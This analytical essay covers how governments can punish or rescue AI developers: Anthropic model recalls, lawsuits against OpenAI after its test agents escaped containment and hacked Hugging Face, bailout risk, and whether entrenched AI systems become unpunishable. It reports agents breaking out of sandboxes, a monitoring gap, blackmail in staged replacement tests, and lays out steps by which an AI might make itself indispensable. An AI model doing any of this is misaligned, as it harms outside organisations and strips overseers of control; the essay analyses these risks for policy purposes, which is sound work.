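The age of the deployment matters because people keep building on a model for as long as they have it. Suppose a company automates one task a week, and each takes two days of work to move to another model. After three days the company has almost nothing to move, but after a year it has 52 tasks, which would take 104 days of work. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 had been deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". That would make the recall enormous by number of users, but few of them can have rebuilt their work around the model between Tuesday and Friday.

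However, the difference in speed exaggerates the difference in difficulty. In June, Anthropic switched the models off and customers had to manage without them. The Pentagon kept using Claude until it had a replacement. It could also have stopped in a day, but its analysts would have had to go back to Excel in the middle of a war. The seven months were therefore the time it took to leave without much disruption.

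The two enforcers also differed in how much their own orders harmed them. The Pentagon was the customer, so the officials who decided on the cut-off led the organization that lost the tool. They had strong reason to notice the damage, and they softened the order with a delay and exemptions. The Commerce Department suffered very little from its order, and many of the people who lost Fable 5 lived abroad and had no say in American policy. An enforcer can carry out a threat more easily when the collateral damage falls on people it does not answer to, so the June order is weaker evidence that a government can tolerate the harm from such a cut-off.

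Neither order suddenly took a long-established AI system away from the general public. The Pentagon's order took effect slowly and covered defense work, while the June order left the older Claude models available. A sudden ban on every Claude model would have affected a year of accumulated work, as the Pentagon's order did, and come without warning, as the June order did.

Substitutes could also disappear if the government applied the same standard to every company, because it would then remove every model with a common flaw instead of just one. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases in the industry. The company had an interest in saying so, but bank regulators faced the same difficulty in March 2023, when many banks had the same weakness.

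## Legal action against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

The government restricted Anthropic's products by direct order, while OpenAI has so far faced lawsuits and investigations, which move more slowly and leave its products on the market. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents left the environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were active there for about two and a half days. According to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026), OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

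### The first responses

After Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, decided that somebody else should, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST filed suit on September 29. It is asking only for an *injunction*, a court order that would forbid OpenAI and its agents to enter computer systems without permission, and not for damages.

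LASST faces two difficulties. As far as it knows, no AI agent has ever hacked it, so it must show that the attack on Hugging Face harmed it in some other way. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Intent is the harder problem, because California's anti-hacking law covers intentional break-ins and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. LASST cites AB 316, a state law that prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own, as Constantin explains in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). But losing that defense does not prove that OpenAI intended the break-in, and a court may still ask what its staff knew. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

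Clough's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee sent letters to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 9. Senators can publish their findings and propose laws, but they cannot fine a company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack, and that it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information on October 14. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It must first obtain an order, and can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

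Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states told it to preserve its records of the attack. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June over ChatGPT's effects on its users. On September 28, Florida cited the attack in asking for a temporary ban on developing new models without independent safeguards and approval.

Florida and California also cite an incident in Australia in June, when an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a government portal for health statistics. OpenAI said the agent had not accessed any personal health data, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. California's complaint describes agents entering foreign government databases that contain sensitive health information. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can enter a database without opening its most sensitive files.

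### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models and by letting agents enter other organizations' systems. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society.

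Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the misconduct. He also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for each violation proven at trial.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks. In one incident, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. The gap supports the claim that the public had an incomplete picture, though some of the unreported incidents may have been minor. The state knows the larger number only because OpenAI supplied it, so a heavy penalty based on that number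 would give other developers less reason to count their own incidents.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. No court has tested these allegations.

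The complaint about being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked outside organizations during tests. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. The FTC's investigation covers both companies. An enforcer also has to start with one company, and OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident it has found.

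The lawsuit could matter even if the state wins no money. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might bring reforms sooner, as deferred prosecution agreements do, but much of that evidence would probably stay private.

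### How large the fines could be

At $2,500 per violation, a $1 billion penalty against one defendant would require 400,000 violations. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000.

The court could instead count a separate violation each time a misleading statement reached someone. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Most of those violations were copies of misleading brochures and similar material. ChatGPT has far more than 400,000 users, so 400,000 violations are conceivable if Bonta can prove that OpenAI's safety promises misled the public. But judges may choose any amount up to $2,500 per violation, and they have to consider how serious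 the conduct was and what the defendant can pay.

OpenAI's revenue is uncertain. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI was taking in close to $70 billion a year at its current rate. A report in August, less than seven weeks earlier, put the rate at just over $40 billion. A jump that large suggests the two figures may measure different things, so the table uses both.

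| Penalty | Amount | Time to take in that much at $40 billion a year | At $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law, 80 violations by each of two defendants | $400,000 | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| California's AI transparency law, 80 violations at the $1 million maximum | $80 million | 18 hours | 10 hours |
| Unfair Competition Law, 400,000 violations by one defendant | $1 billion | 9 days | 5 days |
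| European maximum for providers of general-purpose models, 3 percent of turnover | $1.2–2.1 billion | 11 days | 11 days |

The European figure is probably too high for now, because the European Union's AI Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year and OpenAI has been growing fast. The Act also exempts testing before a model's release, and at least one of the models in the attack was unreleased. California's transparency law is in the table only for comparison, since Bonta's two claims rest on older laws.

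A fine worth a few days' revenue could still be large enough to deter. It has to exceed what the company gained by testing carelessly, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. If a new model would bring in an extra $20 billion a year, and skipping safeguards gets it finished two weeks sooner, the company gains about $770 million in revenue. If half of such violations are discovered, the fine must exceed about $1.5 billion. A fine of $1 billion would then be too small, and the European maximum would be large enough only at the higher revenue figure. If skipping safeguards saved no time, only the price of better containment, a much smaller fine would deter.

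### What an injunction could cost

An injunction could cost OpenAI more than any of these fines. If a court delayed the model in the example by three months, the company would lose $5 billion in revenue, as much as the fines for two million violations at $2,500 each.

California and Florida are asking for very different injunctions. California's would force OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says it is already strengthening both, so the order might do little more than prevent it from abandoning that work later. Florida's could block new models altogether until an outside body approves them.

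Neither would take ChatGPT away from adults who already use it. A limit on development resembles the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's growth, because the company loses future business while its customers keep what they have. The public would lose some benefits of better models but would also face less danger from the tests. A judge therefore has less reason to fear collateral damage from such an order than from one that shut down a working product.

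The court's reach is also limited. The law that Florida invokes provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* doubts that the order would have force elsewhere. California's courts are better placed to restrain OpenAI because it is based in San Francisco.

### Whether OpenAI's importance has protected it

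No enforcer is publicly known to have held back for fear of what a penalty would do to OpenAI's customers or to the economy. California's suit is the best evidence against such a fear, because the state's budget partly depends on OpenAI. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That money helped turn a projected deficit into a surplus. But filing a suit poses little risk to the state. If OpenAI's importance makes California more lenient, the leniency will show when Bonta negotiates a settlement or a judge chooses the remedy.

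The federal government has been more cautious. Hacking is a federal crime, but the only known federal response is inquiries. The need to prove intent is enough to explain this so far, because prosecutors would have to show that a person or the company meant to break into Hugging Face. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that agents simply "break loose" and compares them to tools that do what someone tells them to do. The comparison fits this case badly, because nobody told the agents to do what they did. California's claims avoid much of the difficulty of proving intent, because a business can violate the Unfair Competition Law without intending to.

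The law is also unsettled. The LASST suit appears to be the first public case that tries to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, so a prosecutor could reasonably wait for a ruling.

Political support for the industry is harder to separate from OpenAI's importance. The Trump administration has mostly left AI companies alone, arguing that the United States must win a race with China. Trump wrote in September that he would "only encourage AI", but that the Justice Department and other agencies would "rein things in if we have to". This support may well make federal officials more lenient. But an official who wants the American industry to win can be lenient with OpenAI even if its customers could switch to Google or Anthropic. The lack of a substitute, which protected Boeing, is a different reason for leniency. The two reasons could lead to different decisions if only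 one American developer had broken the law.

### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its own work twice. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. On September 20 an agent escaped from its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, and their internal use with tools, for 11 days.

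During the second pause, OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of agents try to escape from them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. In a separate review, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

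The pauses covered internal work, so customers could keep using the models OpenAI had already released. This suggests that a court could order a halt of a week or two without much harm to the public. A six-month halt might hurt OpenAI more, especially if its competitors kept training. The pauses are weak evidence about whether outside pressure works. Investigators were already asking questions in September, but a second escape gave OpenAI good reason to stop anyway.

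A voluntary pause can also weaken the case for a compulsory one. When Florida filed its motion on September 28, OpenAI answered that it had already paused training and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place", as quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Florida wanted an independent body to make that judgment, but OpenAI made it alone and resumed training on October 1. It described the decision publicly on October 23.

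## Whether a government would rescue a failing AI company

OpenAI could also go bankrupt without breaking any law, and the government would then have to decide whether to rescue it. OpenAI's executives drew attention to this question in November 2025.

### The "backstop" remark

On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop", or guarantee, to help finance the chips in data centers. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to OpenAI. The next day, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. Friar said that using the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

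In an interview released the same week, Altman had called the government the "insurer of last resort" for AI. He explained that he meant disasters, such as a huge cyberattack, not a company's debts.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, and that rivals would replace any leading developer that failed. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) cites unnamed officials who said the idea was not under consideration. Sacks was in effect arguing that OpenAI has good substitutes, such as Google and Anthropic.

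Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not reassured. In a letter to the White House that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she wrote that OpenAI might be trying to "entangle itself with the federal government and the broader economy" so that the government would have to step in. Her main evidence was that OpenAI had asked the White House in October 2025 to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. The company had also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of power grid equipment.

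OpenAI had asked for public support, but not for a rescue. A tax credit does not commit the government to any later help. A loan guarantee comes closer to such a commitment, because a government that must repay the lenders after a default has a reason to keep the borrower in business.

Altman denied that OpenAI was trying to become too big to fail. OpenAI needs computing power, so its deals with suppliers don't prove that it was following the strategy Warren suspected. But a company can become hard for a government to let fail without planning to.

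In her second letter, Warren put OpenAI's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and estimated that its revenue could fall short by up to $300 billion. The estimate is rough because it omits revenue before 2028, which would narrow the gap, and all costs outside the commitments, which would widen it. OpenAI's revenue has since grown faster than the company forecast at the time, but in the first quarter of 2026 it still spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*.

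### How one failure could spread

Companies other than the AI developers do much of the borrowing for AI. Those with the largest data centers, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. They also use "shadow borrowing", a term from *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. For example, to build a $10 billion data center, a cloud company and its partners might set up a separate firm, put in $2 billion and have that firm borrow the other $8 billion from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. The cloud company rents the finished building, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

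If an AI developer that was going to use the building goes bankrupt, the cloud company still owes the rent. If the cloud company's contract lets it leave early, the funds and their investors take the loss. Banks can also lose money, because they lend to both the funds and the separate firms. Funds of this kind have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios, according to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*.

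Suppliers also invest in their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promised to invest $100 billion in OpenAI over time, and OpenAI agreed to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, which had committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its future orders. Such deals also make demand look stronger than it is, since part of the supplier's revenue is money it invested in the customer.

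Chips can serve as collateral for loans, but their value depends on the same demand as the borrower's income. Suppose a data center company borrows $80 million against chips worth $100 million. If only its main customer fails, the lender can seize the chips and resell them for close to their full value. If demand for AI has fallen everywhere, the chips may sell for only $40 million. The BIS also warns that companies may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender, because the terms of many deals are secret. If two lenders were each owed $80 million against the same chips, a $40 million sale would repay only a quarter of their combined loans.

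The stock market could spread the damage to people who have never lent to an AI company. American shares make up about 64 percent of a leading global index, and American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the 1990s. If shares lost $10 trillion in value and households cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $300 billion.

### Many companies making the same bet

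In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees wrote in *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". The BIS published the paper, but not as its official view. In its annual report that June, the BIS was more worried. It estimated that the five largest data center operators would spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026, with spending growing faster than their earnings. The cost of insuring some AI companies' debt against default had begun to rise. Some private credit funds were selling assets to repay investors who wanted their money back. The war with Iran had also raised oil prices, so central banks might have to raise interest rates while AI companies were borrowing heavily.

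The two judgments are partly compatible. The January paper already said that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations, and the June report examined what would happen if they did not. The report compared the boom with the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s, in which a real technological advance attracted too much money and a recession followed. In August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned in a published letter (FSB 2026) that investors' borrowing and optimism about AI could worsen a fall in share prices.

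The June report also explains why AI companies might collectively overspend. If each expects only a few to survive, it tries to outspend the others. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth 100, and each wins a share equal to its share of total spending. Each does best by spending 16 if the others do the same. Together they spend 80 to win 100, so each keeps 4. If the market turns out to be worth only 50, each receives 10 and loses 6. In the pessimistic case of the BIS's more detailed model, where AI adds half as much to productivity as expected and some financing becomes unavailable, the industry as a whole can also lose money.

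The banks in the herding model choose the same risk so that they will be rescued. The five companies in the example don't expect a rescue, and they fail together because they compete for the same market. The government still faces the same problem afterward as it does with the banks. Sacks's promise assumed that rivals could replace a failed developer, but after a shared loss the rivals may be short of money too.

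### Bankruptcy without depositors

A single AI company is easier to let fail than a bank. American bankruptcy law allows a company to keep operating while a court stops its creditors from seizing its assets, and lenders who finance it then can be repaid first. This would not work for a bank, because its customers' deposits are part of its debt. If a court had frozen Continental Illinois's debts, its customers could not have paid their bills, whereas an AI company's customers have at most paid in advance for a subscription.

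A buyer could also take over the company's models and run them on other computers. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, so it might be able to offer some of OpenAI's models even without buying the company. Similarly, railways built during the mania of the 1840s kept carrying passengers after many of their investors had lost money. The harm to the public came mostly from the collapse in investment.

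Somebody would still have to pay for computing power during the bankruptcy. Suppose that, of the $2.22 OpenAI spent for each dollar of revenue, $1.30 went to developing new models. It could stop that work and serve its existing customers for 92 cents per dollar of revenue. The actual split may be less favorable. Altman said in January 2025 that even the $200-a-month subscription was losing money, because customers used it more than expected. A bankrupt company might have to raise prices or limit use, and it would need a buyer before its models fell too far behind its competitors'.

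Selling the company would be harder in a general crisis. Other AI companies would have little money to spend, and the government might block a foreign buyer on security grounds. Losses could also spread quickly, even without depositors withdrawing money. A BIS official said that a correction could unfold "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because so much of the money comes from hedge funds and private credit (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). Lichtenberg also cites an economist's estimate that AI accounts for nearly half of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe.

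The government is therefore more likely to rescue an AI company's lenders than the company itself. The Dodd-Frank Act bans emergency loans to a single firm, but not programs open to a whole market. In 2020 the Federal Reserve used such programs to support the corporate bond market. A similar program could keep credit available to ordinary businesses during an AI crash, but it would also help investors who had lent too much to AI companies.

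### The president and Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 the government intervened at Nvidia, which was profitable and needed no money. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the following days. Its shares had already been falling along with other technology shares after Democrats won control of Congress. *NVIDIA-Aktie steigt* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that they lost almost half their value between early October and the November low.

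On November 17 Nvidia's chairman said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. President Trump and senior officials then lobbied the directors, who voted on November 22 to reinstate him. "The board decided to do what we wanted to do," Trump told CNBC, as quoted in *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump* (Boyle, Green and Trentmann). Nvidia gained more than $900 billion in market value in one day.

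Trump feared that Huang's departure was dragging down the stock market and that a Chinese company might hire him, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top*. He also had personal reasons to help. Huang had advised the White House and donated to the president's ballroom project, and Trump's Nvidia shares were worth $6 million to $71 million in September, according to an estimate in IBTimes UK's *Trump's NVIDIA Stake Idea Puts His Estimated $6M-$71M Stock Holdings in Focus*. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

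The episode shows that this administration will act quickly when AI shares fall. It is weaker evidence that the administration would pay for a bailout, since reinstating Huang cost taxpayers nothing. Investors and the president also treated Huang as very hard to replace, which complicates the argument that managers are easier to punish than companies because someone else can do their job.

### Public stakes in AI companies

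OpenAI has offered to donate between 1 and 5 percent of its equity to a public fund that would pay returns to citizens, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent was worth $42.6 billion. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* reports that Altman wanted other leading AI companies to contribute too, and that the plan would probably need approval from Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would give the government 50 percent of the leading companies, along with voting rights and board seats.

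Trump has also raised the idea of a government stake in Nvidia, though as of December 1 he had not discussed it with the company. The government bought about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025. The same percentage of Nvidia would cost about $375 billion, according to finanzen.at's *Did President Trump Just Give Another Reason to Buy Nvidia Stock?* (2026).

The government acquired its stake in AIG in 2008 as part of a rescue. OpenAI's offer would make the government an owner before any rescue, so it would lose money if the company went bankrupt. A 5 percent stake would add little to the financial case for a rescue, because the government would not spend $100 billion to save a $43 billion investment. The political effect could be larger if millions of people received payments from the fund and blamed the government when the payments stopped.

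The size of the stake also affects how the government would punish the company. If the government owned 5 percent and imposed a $10 billion fine, it would collect $10 billion and lose about $0.5 billion as a shareholder. If it owned 50 percent, it would lose $5 billion as a shareholder. An order that halved the value of an $852 billion company would cost a 5 percent owner $21 billion and a 50 percent owner $213 billion. Sanders's plan would give the government direct power over the company's decisions but make severe penalties much more expensive to impose. Hungary's government faced the same conflict as the owner of its factories.

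### Promises not to pay

On October 29, 2026, House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies. It would rule out emergency loans, public investment in failing companies and large payments to departing executives, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff planned to introduce a similar resolution after Thanksgiving. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but such a resolution is not binding even if it passes, and Bernanke said that this sort of declaration would not be credible by itself.

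The House resolution contains two useful ideas. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, it opposes giving companies "exceptional regulatory support" as well as money, so it also covers rescues that would not appear in the budget. It also calls for helping workers, retirees and others hurt by a crash. If Congress arranged that help in advance, letting companies fail would do less harm, so a future government would find it easier to refuse a rescue.

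Whether a promise of no bailout is more credible than in 2008 depends on how many companies fail. Suppose one developer's bankruptcy would cost the public 5 units and a rescue 20. The government would let it fail. If the whole industry fails and lending to other businesses falls sharply, doing nothing might cost 200 and supporting the credit markets 80, so the government would break its promise. Investors who expect this have good reason to avoid a company weaker than its rivals, but less reason to avoid a risk that all the companies share.

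Trump's view of AI also weakens the promise. He sees the industry as essential to competing with other countries and as an engine of the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A president with that view may want to save a developer even if its customers could easily switch to another.

Unlike the largest banks, AI developers and the companies that build their data centers have no legal duty in the United States to hold extra capital, issue loss-absorbing debt or write living wills. Bankruptcy law may be enough if one of them fails, but it does little to protect the credit markets if many default at once.

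## Whether an AI system in wide use could become unpunishable

If an AI developer goes bankrupt, a buyer can keep its models running. An enforcer can also remove a model while its developer stays in business. The collateral damage from removing a model depends on how much other work relies on it, and a model with enough users might become as hard to remove as a large bank is to close.

### Sanctions on developers, users and systems

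Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, and the system rejects people because of where they live. A regulator can fine the developer that built the system or the bank that used it. The people who run these organizations can foresee a fine, so a credible threat of one may make them more careful.

The regulator can also order a change to the system itself. The mildest change is a restriction, which takes away some of the system's tasks. A rollback replaces the system with an earlier version, and retraining changes its behavior with new examples or feedback. The most severe step is withdrawal, which stops anyone from using the system.

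Developers sometimes take such steps without being ordered to. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes two examples from OpenAI's ChatGPT. In April 2025, the company rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. That September, it confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked.

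### When a sanction works as an incentive

The April rollback was a repair. It did not depend on giving the system an incentive, so it would have worked equally well on a system that could not predict anything.

A repair can be worth its collateral damage even if it deters nobody, as with the cap on Boeing's production. Suppose a faulty AI system does 3 units of harm a month, and removing it would do 12 units of harm to its users while they find a replacement. Removal is worthwhile if the system's harm would otherwise have continued for more than four months.

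A sanction works as an incentive only if an AI system predicts it and behaves better to avoid it. The sanction must also interfere with something the system is trying to achieve. For example, an agent halfway through a task has a reason to avoid being shut down, but it loses that reason once the task is finished.

The sanction must also be more likely after a violation than after good behavior, but developers retire well-behaved models too. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 641 days, or about 21 months. Suppose a model with the same expected life breaks a rule after ten months, and there is a 10 percent chance that the developer finds out and withdraws it at once. Withdrawal would cut its service by 11 months, so its expected loss is 1.1 months. That would be a weak deterrent even for a model that valued its time in service.

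An enforcer can deter an AI system that has a stake in staying in service, but that stake also gives the system a reason to make its own removal expensive. Threats have no effect on a system without such a stake, though it also has no reason to resist removal. Enforcers rarely have to choose between these two kinds of target when they deal with firms, because a firm's owners nearly always want it to survive. With AI systems, enforcers may do better with one that they cannot deter but can easily repair.

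### The argument step by step

An AI system could become unpunishable in the following way:

1. The system does work that the public cannot do without.
2. People lose the skill to do that work themselves.
3. Many organizations rely on the same model, so its withdrawal interrupts all of them at once.
4. The enforcer therefore hesitates to withdraw it, even after serious harm.
5. A system that can predict this hesitation has a reason to make itself needed.

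There is some evidence that AI does essential work, though less than its popularity suggests. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey in which about three quarters of British financial firms said they used AI. A year later, the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that financial institutions appeared to make little use of generative AI for critical functions. Both findings are old for a fast-moving field. The Pentagon's use of Claude in a war is better evidence that a model can become important within about a year.

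Even when a model does essential work, another model may be able to replace it. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. Shelby recommends that firms put a layer of software between their applications and the model, so that they can change models without rewriting everything else. They would still have to check that the new model gives acceptable answers.

Open-weight models offer another substitute. Their developers publish the learned parameters, so other organizations can run copies themselves. These models have tended to trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. If the gap is six months, an organization that loses its closed model falls back to roughly what the best models could do six months earlier. That is probably adequate for work it was already doing then, but not for tasks that only the newest models can handle. However, an enforcer willing to withdraw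 an open-weight model might still be unable to, because nobody can recall the copies that users have downloaded.

Loss of human skill is plausible, but it is hard to say how common it is. Shelby warns that a manual process may waste away once AI has replaced it, but gives no figures. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found early evidence of lost skill at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from about 28 percent before its introduction to 22 percent afterward, though other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. Pentagon staff, by contrast, could still go back to Excel, although it was slower. Lost skill also matters less if another model can take over, so it is most dangerous when an enforcer has to remove every model with the same flaw.

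Reliance on a shared model is the AI version of the too-many-to-fail problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows mathematically why adding users does not diversify the risk. If every bank uses the same model, which has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in a given year, the chance that all of them are in trouble at once is 1 percent, whether there are 100 banks or 1,000.

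Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but wrote in a personal capacity, conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk. Their analysis concerns faults, but withdrawing a model would affect the same banks. Unlike an accident, an enforcer can stagger the disruption, for example by letting ten banks switch each month. This helps only if the public can tolerate the harm in the meantime.

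Whether the enforcer hesitates to withdraw a system depends on its alternatives. It may be able to remove one version and leave others in place, as the American government did in June 2026 when it restricted two new Claude models. It can also restrict a single use. Suppose that withdrawing a system would deprive the public of 50 units of benefit, and that one task in twenty causes all the harm. If every task is equally valuable, blocking the harmful one loses only 2.5 units. Blocking individual tasks does not work for a flaw that affects everything the system does, such as a general tendency to deceive users.

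The idea that an AI system would make itself needed is mostly conjecture. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that staying in operation can help a system reach a goal even if survival was never a goal in itself. They add that this does not mean every capable system will seek power or resist intervention. In staged tests Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. But the tests left the models few other options, and threatening one fictional executive is much easier than making an industry dependent on a system.

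A system that tried to become unpunishable might write software that only it could maintain. Careless human programmers also write code that nobody else can follow, so an inspector would struggle to tell whether the system had done it on purpose.

The developer could also want the system to be hard to replace, because it profits if customers find it hard to leave. It may design products whose stored memories and custom agents do not transfer to a competitor. The enforcer would then face the same difficulty even if the system had no interest in its own survival. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. By this definition, a hospital that could not treat patients without a particular model would have lost some control, even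 if the model had only ever followed instructions.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had built with GPT-4o. Sam Altman soon announced that paying users would get GPT-4o back.

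Removing GPT-4o was a product change, not a punishment, but it was partly corrective. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) analyzed 150 posts from the first two days of the protest. Emotional attachment, such as describing the model as a trusted partner, appeared in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. Naito searched for reactions to the removal, mostly on X, so these figures don't measure how many of ChatGPT's users felt this way. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. They show that the protest lasted, and that users also disputed whether the replacement was adequate and OpenAI's decisions reasonable.

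GPT-5 could do the same kinds of work as GPT-4o, but these users could not replace GPT-4o's particular manner of conversation. A model can therefore become hard to withdraw if enough customers are attached to it, even if, like GPT-4o, it is not essential in the way a payment system is. Naito argues that such attachment makes later safety changes politically or commercially difficult.

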